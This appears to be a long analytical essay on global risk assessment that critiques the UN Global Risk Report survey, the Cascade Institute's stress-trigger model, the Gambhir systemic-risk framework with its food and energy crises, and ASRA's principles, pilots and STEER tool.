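Of the responses kept, 83 came from representatives of member states, one per state, so the other 110 UN members are missing. The remaining 1,028 came from 436 risk experts and academics, 387 people in civil society organisations, 106 in business, 86 UN employees and 13 others. The *UN Global Risk Report* website describes all 1,028 as "risk professionals", and Dawn's *UN risk report warns world is unprepared for future crises* calls the respondents "leaders". Both descriptions are generous, since fewer than half of the 1,028 were in the expert group.

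The survey represents sub-Saharan Africa better than the Forum's 2026 survey did, with almost a fifth of respondents from the region compared with under 6 per cent. But Asia is badly under-represented.

| Region | Share of 2024 respondents | Approximate share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and Northern America | 46.3% | 14% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 19.7% | 15% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 10.0% | 8% |
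| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 8.1% | 29% |
| Central and Southern Asia | 7.1% | 26% |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 6.4% | 7% |
| Oceania | 2.4% | under 1% |

The two most populous regions have more than half of the world's people but supplied 15 per cent of the answers. The UN doesn't describe any weighting by population, so the global importance ranking leans towards Europe and North America.

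A less visible bias comes from how the UN defined its groups. The civil society organisations all had consultative status with the UN, and the businesses belonged to the UN Global Compact, whose members pledge to follow UN principles. Together with member states' representatives and UN staff, these two groups made up about 60 per cent of the sample.

The choice of respondents matters most for the questions about the UN and similar bodies. Respondents chose joint action by several governments as the most effective response to risk, with 2,802 of roughly 9,960 mentions. But people who had given up on the UN were unlikely to hold consultative status with it, so the survey is weak evidence that others share the respondents' faith in multilateral action.

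For the second round, the United Nations surveyed about 1,300 people in 155 countries, up from 136 in the first. The wider coverage is welcome but doesn't guarantee a more balanced sample, because a single respondent is enough to add a country to the total.

### Two rankings, often confused

Large-scale war rose in both of the UN's main rankings, from tenth to fourth in importance and from 21st to fifth in imminence. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo was one of the few outlets to report the two rankings separately, in *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위*.

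The UN's own news service will have given many readers a different impression. Its article, which also appeared on allAfrica as *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk*, opened by saying that war now "tops their list of fears". War topped neither ranking, and the same article later reported that climate inaction was still the most important risk overall. The article also included a better summary, that war was the only risk in the top six on all four of the survey's measures (importance, imminence, connections to other risks, and lack of preparedness).

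Xinhua lists the other big changes in imminence. A global financial crisis and supply chain collapse each rose 12 places, and cybersecurity breakdown rose seven. Biodiversity decline dropped 17 places, large-scale pollution dropped ten, and natural resource shortages and biorisks each dropped eight.

Climate inaction stayed first in importance. Negative outcomes of AI and other new technologies rose five places to 12th, while biorisks fell from 11th to 19th and new pandemics from 12th to 20th, the largest falls in importance. Biodiversity's much larger fall was in imminence.

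Even these shifts may reflect fairly small changes in opinion. On the 2024 scores, a risk could drop from 12th to 20th by losing only 1.7 points out of a possible 49, or rise from 10th to 4th by gaining 2.4.

The first round, in 2024, has no exact counterpart to the 36 per cent of respondents who expected a large-scale war within a year, because its options went from "currently occurring" to "in 1–7 years". The 36 per cent figure alone therefore doesn't show how much expectations rose, although the jump in the imminence ranking suggests that they rose a lot.

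Differences between the two samples could have caused some of the movement. In 2024, respondents in sub-Saharan Africa ranked a new pandemic higher than people elsewhere did, so a smaller African share in 2026 would have lowered its overall rank even if nobody had changed their mind. Regional mix can't explain all of the movement, though, because rankings also changed within regions. According to allAfrica, pandemics and biorisks dropped out of the top ten in every region. War and geopolitical tensions were both in the top five in six of the seven regions, compared with one region two years before. A different mix of occupations might explain these changes within regions.

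The 2026 survey also identified 705 connections between risks. Its 28 risks allow only 28 × 27 = 756 one-way links, so if the UN counted each link once, respondents collectively identified 93 per cent of all possible links. In that case, the total is little help in understanding how crises spread, and the useful information is how many respondents chose each link. In both rounds, they most often chose the link between geopolitical tensions and war, which is unsurprising.

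### What a fall in rank shows

Biodiversity decline dropped 17 places in the ranking of imminence over two years, even though it was already happening. This could happen only because people saw it differently, because different people answered, or because people came to regard other dangers as nearer.

Because ranks are relative, some risks must fall when others rise. The four largest rises in imminence totalled 47 places, so other risks had to fall by a combined 47 places or more, even if respondents thought them just as close as before.

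According to allAfrica, the UN cautions that environmental risks lower down the list have become less visible but no less dangerous. *What the Global Risks Report 2026 really says about the urgency of environmental threats* (Buckup, 2026) makes much the same point about short-term perceptions in the Forum's survey.

The United Nations Global Risk Report adds that issues which draw less attention often lose funding too. If so, a perception ranking could do harm even when every number in it is correct. Suppose a health ministry sees that pandemics have dropped eight places and cuts its stockpile of protective equipment. The country is then less prepared for a danger that is as large as before. A cautious reader might instead take the same drop as a reason to defend the budget, since support for it is probably weakening. The ministry can't determine from the ranking alone which response is right.

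### Three commitments

Guterres ended the first report with three commitments, which makes it easier to hold to account than most publications of its kind:

- to create "immediately" a task team on risks in the information ecosystem, concentrating on how false information affects the UN's own work
- to finalise, by December 2025, standard procedures for anticipating and responding to complex global shocks, in line with the Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in 2024
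- to publish a second report by December 2026, tracking changes in perception and giving updates on progress in reducing risks

The UN published the second report more than three months before the deadline, but it is less clear whether it kept the whole of that promise. The six key findings listed on its page for the new edition all concern what respondents think, not whether institutions have reduced any risks.

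It is unclear whether the United Nations has met the first two commitments. The UN doesn't mention the task team or the procedures on that page, and neither Xinhua nor Hürriyet Daily News mentioned them in reporting the launch. The UN may have completed both, but readers shouldn't have to search to find out. A table at the front of each edition, listing the previous edition's commitments with a date and a result for each, would show whether they were met.

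The commitments are also narrow. Only one of the eleven global vulnerabilities the UN had named, false information, got its own commitment, though the shock procedures could in principle help with several others. All three commitments concern the UN's internal work, which is reasonable because a Secretary-General can't make commitments for governments. None names the official responsible, so no particular person has to explain a missed deadline. This is partly why some reformers want a UN systemic risk officer.

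### Should a review rest on a survey?

The United Nations makes the best argument for surveying perceptions of risk, which is that they help decide which policies people will support. Someone negotiating an agreement on pandemics or debt needs to know who already cares about the issue. In 2024, for instance, a global financial crisis and the spread of armed and criminal groups made the top ten only in sub-Saharan Africa and in Latin America and the Caribbean. A diplomat seeking allies for reform of international lending could use that finding, even if it doesn't show whether a crisis is coming.

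Surveys can also identify barriers to action. In 2024, respondents most often cited weak governance or coordination (1,568 mentions), followed by a lack of political consensus (1,388). For false information, they pointed more to gaps in data, accountability and communication. Satellites and economic databases don't record these barriers, so asking people is a sensible way to start.

The UN could have made more use of this strength. Its survey asked respondents to choose and rank the five risks that multilateral institutions should tackle first, which measures political support more directly than ratings of likelihood or severity do, but the first report doesn't give the results. The report also ranks the risks by region but not by type of respondent, beyond stating that all the groups agreed on the most pressing ones. Readers therefore can't compare the answers of the 83 government representatives,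 who have the most say over what the UN does, with those of the 436 experts.

A survey isn't a good foundation for a whole review, because the importance score gives equal weight to everyone who rates a risk, whether or not they know anything about it. The UN asked respondents for their fields of expertise but doesn't say it gave a virologist's view of pandemics more weight than a banker's.

Respondents in 2024 ranked space-based events last for importance, but they also thought institutions were less prepared for them than for any other risk. Because of the low importance score, space-based events were not included among the eleven vulnerabilities. That may be right, but a survey of a thousand people from mostly unrelated fields can't establish how often a severe solar storm hits the Earth or what it would do to power grids. Those questions need physicists and engineers with records to study.

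A survey would be more useful if it were published beside an assessment of the evidence. If researchers thought a danger serious and officials didn't, governments would know they had to persuade people of the danger before asking them to pay for precautions. If both groups thought it serious and nothing was happening, the obstacle might be money or disagreement over who should act. The UN could have started doing this in 2024 by publishing the Pardee Center's likelihood estimates next to its respondents' ratings.

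## Assessing systems instead of listing risks

Adding researchers' estimates to its respondents' ratings would still have left the UN with a list of 28 separate risks. In 2008 and again in 2022, food and energy prices surged together, and the damage depended heavily on the links between the two markets. Two methods published in 2025 try to analyse such links. The Cascade Institute looks for slow changes that weaken several global systems at once, while Ajay Gambhir and colleagues set out the steps of a full assessment. Both methods explain past crises well, but there is much less evidence that they help people anticipate new ones.

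### Slow stresses and sudden triggers

*Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) makes three criticisms of the risk reports that investors rely on. Some reports put sudden events and long processes on the same list, as the Forum does with an asset bubble bursting and biodiversity loss. Others don't separate things that might happen from things already happening, such as climate inaction in the UN's survey. Nearly all the reports explain poorly how one threat causes another, a weakness that Homer-Dixon also saw in the Forum's 2024 edition.

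Their alternative is the stress–trigger–crisis model, which the Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) had already set out. A stress builds over years or decades and weakens a system's ability to recover from shocks. A trigger unfolds in seconds to weeks and pushes the weakened system out of its normal range. The crisis lasts until the system settles into its previous state or a new one.

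With Covid-19, the trigger was a virus that passed to humans and spread quickly. The stresses included growing contact between people and animals, fast global transport and hospitals in poor condition. Lawrence and colleagues think health systems have since gone back to roughly where they were, but with exhausted staff and more misinformation about vaccines, which would leave them weaker when the next virus arrives.

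The distinction matters because triggers are largely random in time and place, whereas researchers can track stresses and governments can sometimes reduce them. The institute attributes the damage from Canada's 2023 wildfire season, the worst on record, to a hotter climate and to how people use land and manage forests. Several leaders simply blamed lightning and unattended campfires at the time, but lightning and carelessness have always started fires and don't explain why these fires did so much damage.

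To count as a global stress, something has to meet four criteria:

- it is a process, such as growing links between banks, and not a single event
- it demonstrably weakens a system's ability to recover, so that recovery takes longer or costs more
- it operates over years or decades
- it spans several continents or affects most of humanity

The recovery criterion is the hardest to meet because it requires measuring how long recovery takes and showing that it is getting slower or more expensive. The institute's profile of the food system gives good reasons to think that the food supply is fragile, but no figures on how it recovered from past shocks.

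Lawrence and colleagues identify 14 stresses and trace their effects on nine global systems, including "social order" (how countries are governed) and "world order" (relations between countries).

| Stress | Systems it affects |
|---|---|
| Climate heating | Climate, ecology, health, economy, food, infrastructure |
| Ecological degradation | Ecology, climate, food, health |
| Toxicity | Ecology, health, food, economy |
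| Zoonotic disease transfer (from animals to people) | Health, food, ecology, economy |
| Demographic divergence | Health, economy, social order |
| Industrial food production | Food, climate, ecology, energy, social order |
| Changing energy supply | Energy, climate, ecology, economy, food, infrastructure |
| Financial interconnectedness | Economy, social order, energy |
| Economic headwinds | Economy, social order, world order, infrastructure, health |
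| Economic inequality | Economy, social order, world order, health |
| Ideological fragmentation and polarisation | Social order, world order, economy, climate, ecology, health |
| Political-institutional decay | Social order, world order, economy, climate |
| Geopolitical transition | World order, social order, economy, climate |
| Propagation of artificial intelligence | Infrastructure, economy, world order, social order, energy, food |

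That makes 64 of a possible 126 links. The institute seems to have been more selective than the UN's respondents, but 64 is still a lot to monitor. Twelve of the 14 stresses affect the economy. Lawrence and colleagues warn that the counts measure how widely a stress reaches, not how severe it is.

The table omits some important links. It doesn't link financial interconnectedness to food, though the profile of financial interconnectedness mentions in passing that it affects food much as it affects energy. It also doesn't link geopolitical transition, the shift from American dominance to several competing powers, to food or energy, though the energy profile discusses how Russia has used its oil and gas exports to support its invasion of Ukraine. A reader who relied on the table alone could miss how the 2022 crisis spread.

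The list also depends on the kind of report that the institute criticises. Lawrence and colleagues surveyed global risk reports, including the Forum's and the UN's, and chose the issues that met their definition and seemed most threatening. Sorting those issues better makes them clearer but is unlikely to reveal a danger that every report has overlooked. The selection also involves judgement. A preliminary list on the Cascade Institute's website had 12 stresses.

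### Following one stress: industrial food production

Rice, maize and wheat supply 60 per cent of the calories people eat. About 85 per cent of countries have low or marginal food self-sufficiency, much of the trade depends on a few long-distance routes, and a small number of companies dominate every stage from farm inputs to retail. Specialisation makes farming more efficient, and trade can help a country through a bad harvest. But a crop disease, a blocked strait or an export ban can now hurt many countries at once.

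To track this stress, Lawrence and colleagues recommend existing sources, including production statistics from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), hunger maps from the FAO and the World Food Programme, and a tracker of export restrictions on food and fertiliser. They don't say what level of any indicator should cause alarm. The sources measure different things. Production statistics can show whether supply is becoming more concentrated, which is the stress itself. A hunger map shows the harm after it has started, and an export ban is a quick decision that looks more like a trigger.

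One way to turn the statistics into an indicator is to add up the squared market shares, a common measure of concentration. Suppose five countries supply 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of the world's wheat exports. The index is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.26. If ten countries supplied 10 per cent each, it would be 0.10. A standing review could publish this figure every year so that readers could see whether the stress was growing. It would still need evidence from past shocks before calling any particular value dangerous.

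The institute traces how food production affects four other systems. Food production generates about 30 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, which heat the climate. It damages ecosystems by replacing varied landscapes with single crops and adding too much nitrogen and phosphorus. It keeps demand for fossil fuels high, because farmers need them for machinery, fertiliser and transport. When food becomes scarce or expensive, people lose trust in their institutions and sometimes revolt. The hotter climate and damaged ecosystems in turn make crops harder to grow.

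### The food and energy crises of 2008 and 2022

Gambhir, Albert and colleagues (2025) built the method in *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* by working backwards from two crises. Homer-Dixon and Megan Shipman of the Cascade Institute are among the paper's many co-authors, and the paper uses the institute's terms, so agreement between its method and the institute's isn't independent support for either.

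Before 2008, demand for energy and food was rising. Ageing oil fields were yielding less energy for each unit of energy spent on extraction, and agricultural productivity was falling. When oil prices surged, fertiliser and farm fuel became more expensive. Biofuels also became more attractive, so farmers used some cropland to grow crops for fuel. A long drought in Australia then hit a food system with little spare capacity. Financial speculation made prices more volatile, and governments pushed them up further by restricting food exports.

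Researchers dispute the importance of many of these factors, but Gambhir and colleagues regard the link between energy and food prices as well established. The consequences included widespread political instability, and the oil shock slowed growth in the United States and Europe.

By the start of 2022, the recovery from Covid-19 lockdowns had stretched supply chains, and food prices were already rising. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then disrupted both energy and food. Many countries depended heavily on grain from Russia and Ukraine, and expensive energy raised the cost of growing food elsewhere. Energy can account for 40 to 50 per cent of the variable costs of growing crops in advanced economies, counting the energy that goes into fertiliser and pesticides. Over 60 million more people were in food crisis in 2022 than in 2021.

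Donors gave about $12 billion for food security in 2022, compared with $3.5 billion in the earlier crisis, but this covered only 61 per cent of what aid agencies had appealed for, down from 92 per cent. By those figures, the shortfall grew from roughly $0.3 billion to $7.7 billion. Governments and agencies had improved their data on hunger after 2008 but, according to critics cited by Gambhir and colleagues, had failed to build lasting resilience.

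Even for these well-studied crises, it isn't obvious which events are stresses and which are triggers. Gambhir and colleagues treat the Australian drought as the trigger in 2008, but the Cascade Institute defines a trigger as lasting weeks at most and gives a drought lasting several seasons as an example of a stress. Gambhir and colleagues also mention Covid-19 among the triggers but draw the recovery from it as a stress. The distinction may not matter for explaining what happened, but it would matter to an official deciding which indicators to check every year and which to check every day.

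### What a ranked list would have missed

A list that scored an oil shock, a drought and a war separately would have missed how they combined, as with Howden's bushfires. Suppose energy price shocks and food price shocks each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring in any year. If the two are unrelated, both will occur in the same year about once a century. If half of all energy shocks bring a food shock with them, and the overall chance of each stays the same, both will occur in the same year about once in twenty years. A ranking of separate risks would be the same in both cases, but the government of a country that imports both food and fuel should prepare very differently for each case.

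Some of the links would probably never have appeared on a list of dangers. Biofuel production looked like a way to cope with expensive oil, and export restrictions protected consumers at home, but both helped raise food prices for everyone else.

A map of the two systems could have shown most of this in advance. Before 2008, analysts knew that making fertiliser takes a lot of energy and that the same field can grow food or fuel. Before 2022, trade statistics showed which countries bought their grain from Russia and Ukraine. Without predicting the invasion, an assessor could have used these facts to warn an import-dependent government that a single event might raise its bills for bread, fuel and fertiliser together. The government would then have had a reason to hold larger grain stocks or find more suppliers, though it would still not have known when to act.

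### Seven steps from power to monitoring

Gambhir and colleagues begin with what they call a system's architecture. Assessors ask what the system's goals are, whom it serves, which other systems it is closely connected to, and why people should worry about harm from it. The goals may conflict. In energy, for example, the goals of governments, businesses and campaigners include reliable supplies, profits and lower emissions.

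Assessors also ask who has power. In the two food crises, those with power included governments that could block exports, suppliers that gained from higher prices, and speculators, while the millions who couldn't afford food or energy had none. The five largest agricultural trading companies made huge profits in 2022. Firms that profit from volatile prices may have little reason to support reforms that would stabilize them, though the 2022 profits don't show that these companies caused the crisis.

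This attention to power helps answer an objection to the idea of a polycrisis. Lawrence and colleagues report in *Global polycrisis* (2024) that some critics think the term hides the capitalist interests behind the world's problems. They reply that a clear definition would help people understand those problems and that arguing over the word is a distraction. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't really answer the critics. Requiring assessors to name who benefits from a fragile system is a better answer.

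The next step is to map the connections, often in workshops where people with different expertise work together to diagram causes and effects. The Cascade Institute uses two kinds of diagram for this. Its domino diagrams show how a crisis spreads from one system to another over time, while its feedback diagrams show where an effect strengthens its own cause.

Assessors then list possible responses, including those already in use, improved versions and new ones. For food and energy, these might be larger local grain stores, less reliance on gas, or an agreement between governments to share emergency supplies. Gambhir and colleagues also want assessors to consider transforming the system itself to make it less risky.

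In the fourth step, assessors look for harm that the responses might cause. A country that replaces piped gas with shipments of liquefied gas needs new port facilities, and it may keep burning gas for longer because it has paid for them. A ban on food exports may hold down prices at home but worsen hunger abroad.

The fifth step is to write storylines of how a crisis could spread, with and without each response. The UN's four scenarios lacked this comparison.

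Where suitable models exist, assessors then simulate the storylines and estimate likelihoods, along with their confidence in those estimates. Gambhir and colleagues reviewed many ways of analysing food and energy systems and found that none was enough on its own to analyse these crises. Storylines can include politics and power, but they don't show which of two responses would prevent more harm. Computer models can compare the responses, but may go badly wrong if they leave out a process that becomes important. Equilibrium models, common in economics, can't represent a system that stays out of balance for a long time.

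The last step is to put the responses into practice, monitor the results and adapt. For food and energy, that means watching how much a country imports, how varied its suppliers are and how well its government could cope. Gambhir and colleagues also want procedures that start when a risk crosses a set threshold, but neither they nor the Cascade Institute proposes the thresholds. Assessors can take the steps in a different order and return to earlier ones.

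Seven practices apply throughout, several drawn from broader principles for systemic risk assessment. They include involving the people most at risk, giving weight to non-human life, inviting others to look for flaws in the analysis, and publishing data and methods. Assessors must also be open about uncertainty that no further research could remove, so that nobody mistakes the results for firm predictions. The advice is sensible, but the paper doesn't give a common scale for expressing uncertainty, so two teams could follow it and still produce statements that readers couldn't compare.

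A full assessment could take many months or even years. Gambhir and colleagues suggest that people with less time use the steps as a checklist, so that they at least know what they have left out. Most governments would probably use the steps this way.

The method also reflects political commitments. Gambhir and colleagues consider nature valuable in its own right and trace today's risks partly to colonialism and the extraction of resources. They suggest that food-crisis scenarios could highlight, among other things, the usefulness of investing in low-carbon, local agriculture. Local farming may well protect people from world prices, but it can also leave them more exposed to a local drought. An assessment should test that trade-off before recommending either course. A standing review that governments of every kind had to accept would still need to examine questions about power without presupposing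 the answers.

### Where does the analysis stop?

If everything is connected, an assessment has no natural end. With nine systems, there are 72 one-way links between pairs and 504 ways for a crisis to pass from one system to a second and then a third. Nobody could study them all properly, and a map showing them all would not help a minister.

Gambhir and colleagues acknowledge that a systemic assessment could come to cover everything, so they start from food and energy and bring in other systems where these affect the story. This kept the work manageable, but someone has to decide which connections are close enough to matter. The choice isn't obvious even for 2008. *Understanding polycrisis* treats the banking crash, the limits on oil supply and the rise in food prices as parts of one entangled crisis, whereas Gambhir and colleagues put food and energy at the centre and bring in finance mainly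 through speculation.

The Cascade researchers face the same difficulty. In the 2024 paper, Lawrence and colleagues divided the world into eight global systems, which they offered as one plausible scheme. They said that finding the boundaries "remains a challenge" because complex systems are open to their surroundings and change together. By 2025 the institute was using nine systems. The change is reasonable, but it affects the results. A banking crisis that causes a recession stays within one system if the scheme treats finance as part of the economy, as the institute's does, but counts as a crisis spreading between systems if finance is a system of its own.

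A standing review could handle this by starting from a decision rather than from the whole world. To advise on how much grain a country should store, for example, assessors can add connections until another one would no longer change the answer. They should also publish which connections they left out and why. Deciding what to include would still require judgement, but specialists in the omitted areas could then challenge it.

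### Hindsight or foresight?

Gambhir and colleagues call their approach "retrodiction", meaning that they explain events after they have happened. They argue that real crises show which factors mattered, whereas people imagining a future crisis face a daunting list of possibilities. That is a good reason to study past crises, but it doesn't show that the method works before a crisis happens, because a method built from two crises will fit those two.

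They also looked only at cases that went badly. To learn which stresses are dangerous, researchers need to compare those cases with years in which the same stresses were present and no crisis followed. If oil prices have often surged without much effect on food, then an arrow from oil to food leaves out whatever made 2008 different.

Gambhir and colleagues also compare their framework with eight others on eleven requirements, and theirs is the only one that fully meets all of them. But they chose the requirements and did the scoring themselves, so the comparison mainly shows that their framework has the features they wanted. Apart from the two crises, the paper's evidence comes from early pilots. In many of these, workshop participants identified connections and possible responses that were new to them. That is useful, but some of the new connections may be unimportant or may not exist.

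The crises of 2008 and 2022 allow a rough test of foresight. Gambhir and colleagues adapted their diagram of the 2008 crisis from a paper that Homer-Dixon and others published in 2015, seven years before the second crisis. That earlier diagram already showed energy costs feeding into food prices, as happened again in 2022. But to explain 2022, Gambhir and colleagues had to add geopolitics and the economic recovery from Covid-19 to the systems they had listed for 2008. A reader of the older diagram would have known how an energy shock could raise food prices, but not that a war between two grain exporters could start the crisis.

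### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The American and Israeli war with Iran has since provided a newer test. In their stress report of November 2025, Lawrence and colleagues named the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, as an energy chokepoint at risk from political instability. They also said that disrupted energy supplies could make fertiliser more expensive and so strain food production. By March 2026, the war had stopped almost all traffic through the strait. About a third of the fertiliser shipped worldwide passes through it, according to *How the Iran war threatens global food supply* (2026), a report from the American public radio station KIOS.

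Much of what the institute described later happened. Urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser, reached its highest price since 2022, according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*. EnterpriseAM's *Stranded fertilizer and costly diesel could cut global harvests in 2027* (2026) reports that four of Bangladesh's five urea plants have shut since March because they can't get liquefied gas.

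The institute deserves some credit for identifying the route before the event, but not much, because Hormuz is among the world's best-known chokepoints and a report that describes 14 stresses and 64 links will probably contain something relevant to almost any crisis. Lawrence and colleagues gave no probability that the strait would close. They discussed it as a route for energy and didn't mention the fertiliser that passes through it.

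The closure is stronger evidence for Gambhir's fourth step, which requires assessors to check responses for new weaknesses. Máximo Torero, the FAO's chief economist, told KIOS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, countries coped with the loss of fertiliser partly by buying more from the Middle East. He said they couldn't do so this time, and that the world has no strategic fertiliser reserve like those for oil. Assessors who had applied the fourth step to the 2022 response would have had to ask what would happen if Gulf supplies failed too, though Gambhir and colleagues didn't raise this example.

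Whether a global food crisis will follow is still uncertain. In September 2026, the International Food Policy Research Institute's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* described "a mixed picture" for fertiliser prices and supplies. EnterpriseAM reports that S&P, a financial data company, has warned that scarce fertiliser, expensive diesel and a strong El Niño could together reduce harvests in 2027. El Niño is a periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to some regions and floods to others.

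### How a causal map could be wrong

The stress–trigger–crisis model is hard to refute as it stands. If a stress worsens without a crisis, its defenders can say that no trigger has occurred yet, and if a shock does little damage, they can say that the system wasn't stressed enough. Lawrence and colleagues write that if stresses keep worsening, some trigger will "almost inevitably" cause a crisis, but they give no deadline, so a year without a crisis can't count against that claim. They do call their report a starting point for monitoring, and they want future research to measure how severe the stresses are and project where they are heading.

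Assessors can make a map testable by turning its arrows into conditional forecasts. With illustrative numbers, an assessor might say, "If Gulf urea exports stay below half their pre-war level until March 2027, there is a 40 per cent chance that Bangladesh's next rice harvest will be at least 5 per cent smaller than the last." A forecast like this doesn't require anyone to predict a war, and once the condition is met, others can score it in the usual way. A team that made fifty of these forecasts would soon learn which of its arrows were reliable.

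Researchers can also test the model on past events. In 2022, grain importers worldwide faced much the same jump in world prices. If the model is right, countries with few suppliers and small grain stocks should have seen hunger rise more, and taken longer to recover, than equally poor countries with many suppliers and large stocks. If they didn't, either the concentration of supply matters less than the Cascade Institute thinks, or the indicators measure the wrong thing.

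## Who takes part: the ASRA principles and pilots

A causal map can include only the connections that someone drawing it knows about. An engineer may know which pumps stop when the power fails, but a district nurse is more likely to know which patients would be in trouble by the evening. The Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment (ASRA), an international network of risk specialists, wants assessors to consult both. The UN Foundation, an American charity that supports the UN's work, hosts the network, and Gambhir directs its work on assessment. ASRA has written eleven principles, tried them in eight pilot projects and built a tool for civil servants based on them. Almost all the evidence on how well the principles and the tool work comes from ASRA itself.

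### How ASRA wrote its principles

*Principles for Just and Effective Systemic Risk Governance* (Richardson, Hendel-Blackford and colleagues, 2026) traces the principles to an August 2022 meeting in Korsør, Denmark, where 22 experts discussed them after a conference on the polycrisis. ASRA began work the following year. A working group revised the draft several times, then the whole network discussed, amended and approved it. Outside evaluators examined the process, but the paper doesn't report what they concluded.

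The 22 experts came from every continent, but the working group that wrote the paper seems to have been narrower. All 18 members list employers in Europe, North America or Japan. We can't tell from this where they come from or what they know (David Jácome-Polit, for instance, used to run resilience policy for the city of Quito), and the wider network could ask for changes. Still, such a narrow range of employers is awkward for a group drafting rules about whose knowledge counts.

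The overarching principle among the eleven is that systemic risk assessment should become a normal part of any decision about the future of human and non-human life. The other ten change different parts of an assessment.

| What changes | Principles | What assessors should do |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Justice; individual and collective agency | Draw on the expertise of vulnerable communities and involve the whole of society |
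| What counts as evidence | Multiple ways of knowing; cross-scale; complexity | Combine disciplines and worldviews, and follow effects between the local and the planetary |
| Whose harm counts | Universal responsibility; non-human sanctity and interdependence | Include future generations and other species |
| How to handle uncertainty | Uncertainty | Admit what nobody knows or can know, and revise as conditions change |
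| What the work is for | Compassion; transformation | Care for everyone involved, and change the systems that produce the risk |

Some of these principles would change an assessment's results. If an assessor measures flood damage by the value of buildings, a flood that ruins a thousand shacks worth $500 each counts as less harmful than one that ruins a single $600,000 villa. An assessor who followed the justice principle would also ask the people in the shacks what they stood to lose, and would presumably reach a different conclusion. The uncertainty principle is less definite because, like Gambhir's framework, it calls for openness about uncertainty but provides no scale for expressing it.

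The principle on non-human life is the most contentious because it makes the "sanctity, inherent value, and agency" of other species central to every assessment. Richardson and colleagues clarify it by contrasting it with the opposite view, that nature exists only for people to use, but many governments would accept neither. They protect a wetland because it prevents floods, without taking a view on whether it has value of its own. Their approach and the ASRA principle often lead to the same policy, but not when a threatened species is of no use to anyone.

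It is also unclear how a species could take part. Chatham House's *Systemic risk, eco-artists, and accessing non-human perspectives* (2025) is an interview with Phil Tovey, who leads ASRA's work on this question. In June 2025 he helped run a workshop in France where each participant spoke for a species, such as a dolphin or a grey fox, and wrote down its ideal future. The organisers merged the texts into one vision, which Tovey admits "didn't make much sense" in some ways. The group then discussed nuclear escalation from the same standpoint. Tovey valued the exercise for showing that very different ways of thinking were possible. That may be true, but nobody can check whether a participant has represented a dolphin well. A review could count harm to other species more reliably by having ecologists estimate the losses and reporting them separately from losses to people.

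### The eight pilots

Richardson and colleagues call their principles hypotheses and propose testing whether people find them clear and usable, whether people follow them, and whether following them leads to the desired results. These are good tests to apply to the pilots.

ASRA gave the pilots $250,000 in total, or about $31,000 each on average, for six months of work in 2024.

| Where | Subject | What the teams did |
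|---|---|---|
| New Delhi, India | Existing responses to systemic risks | Workshops |
| South Africa | Food systems | Workshops with agroecologists, who apply ecology to farming |
| UK and UN | Hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe | Case studies and workshops |
| Ghana | Agriculture and ecosystems | Reading of existing research, and work with participants |
| Chile and Indonesia | Biodiversity under climate change | Modelling and workshops |
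| Vietnam, Papua New Guinea and Tanzania | Carrying out the global agreement to halt biodiversity loss | Reading of existing research, and work with participants |
| São Paulo, Brazil | Food security in a favela | Work with participants |
| Several countries | Social and environmental risk | Data collection and analysis |

Some projects seem to have changed after they were announced. ASRA's *Risk experts test scalable solutions to tackle systemic crises*, which announced the pilots, describes the São Paulo project as a study of the risks that young people in the favela faced during the Covid-19 pandemic. The later list mentions food security instead. If the focus changed because residents told the researchers that food was the bigger problem, that would be a success for participation. ASRA should then say so, because outsiders can't tell it apart from an ordinary change of plan.

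ASRA's *Changing the principles that guide how we assess and respond*, by Sarah Hendel-Blackford, one of the network's directors, gives the fullest account of the lessons from the pilots. Participants found it hard to map systems, though the maps helped them see connections and judge their strength. The language of systemic risk was a barrier in all the pilots. People also wanted examples of real responses that met ASRA's criteria, which include compassion. To the organisers' surprise, telling stories about how the criteria showed up in people's own work helped groups with different interests deal with the tensions between them.

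The lessons about language and mapping are believable partly because they don't make ASRA look good. But they mostly concern whether people could understand and use the method. Neither Hendel-Blackford nor Richardson and colleagues describe a pilot that changed a decision or revealed a danger that an ordinary assessment would have missed.

The people who tested the principles were close to the people who wrote them. ASRA paid for the pilots, its members ran them, and its staff reported the lessons. Zora Kovacic, who worked on the São Paulo pilot, and two employees of TMP, the consultancy responsible for the work in Chile and Indonesia, are among the 18 people who wrote the principles. These ties are normal in a first trial, when the designers mainly want to find out what confuses people, but they make the pilots weak evidence that the method works.

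A more convincing test wouldn't be difficult to arrange. Two teams of similar skill could assess the same risk in the same place with the same budget, but only one would use the principles. Residents, and specialists who didn't know which team had written which report, could then judge what each team had missed.

### A heatwave in STEER

On 14 October 2025, ASRA (2025) launched STEER, the Systemic Tool for Exploring and Evaluating Risks, for policy teams in central government and in agencies such as civil protection. STEER is a guided framework with one pathway for assessing a risk, another for choosing a response, and a library of case studies and data sources, but it doesn't do calculations. When it released a demonstration version in June, ASRA (2025) said users would map how risks arise and interact, consider causes and feedback loops, assess possible responses, and identify steps towards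 a strategy.

Early users applied STEER to extreme heat, among other problems. Suppose officials in a hot city do the same. They first identify the systems a heatwave would strain, such as electricity, hospitals, water and outdoor work, and then trace the links between them. For example, people turn on air conditioners, the grid overloads, and the resulting blackout stops both the air conditioners and the water pumps. The officials would also find a feedback loop, in which air conditioners heat the street and neighbours turn theirs up in response.

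These links have slower underlying causes, such as badly insulated housing and an old grid. ASRA (2025) has also promoted the tool with the question "Who wins and who loses?" In this city, the losers would include building workers and tenants who can't afford to run an air conditioner, while the electricity company might sell more power.

The officials then consider responses, which under ASRA's definition include actions to mitigate a risk, prepare for it, adapt to it or transform the system behind it. Examples here could be planting trees to cool the streets, opening cooling centres with their own generators, moving building work to the early morning, or rewriting the housing code so that homes stay cool without much power. The officials check each response for side effects. Subsidised air conditioning would protect people at home but put more load on the grid, and landlords who insulated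 their flats might raise the rent.

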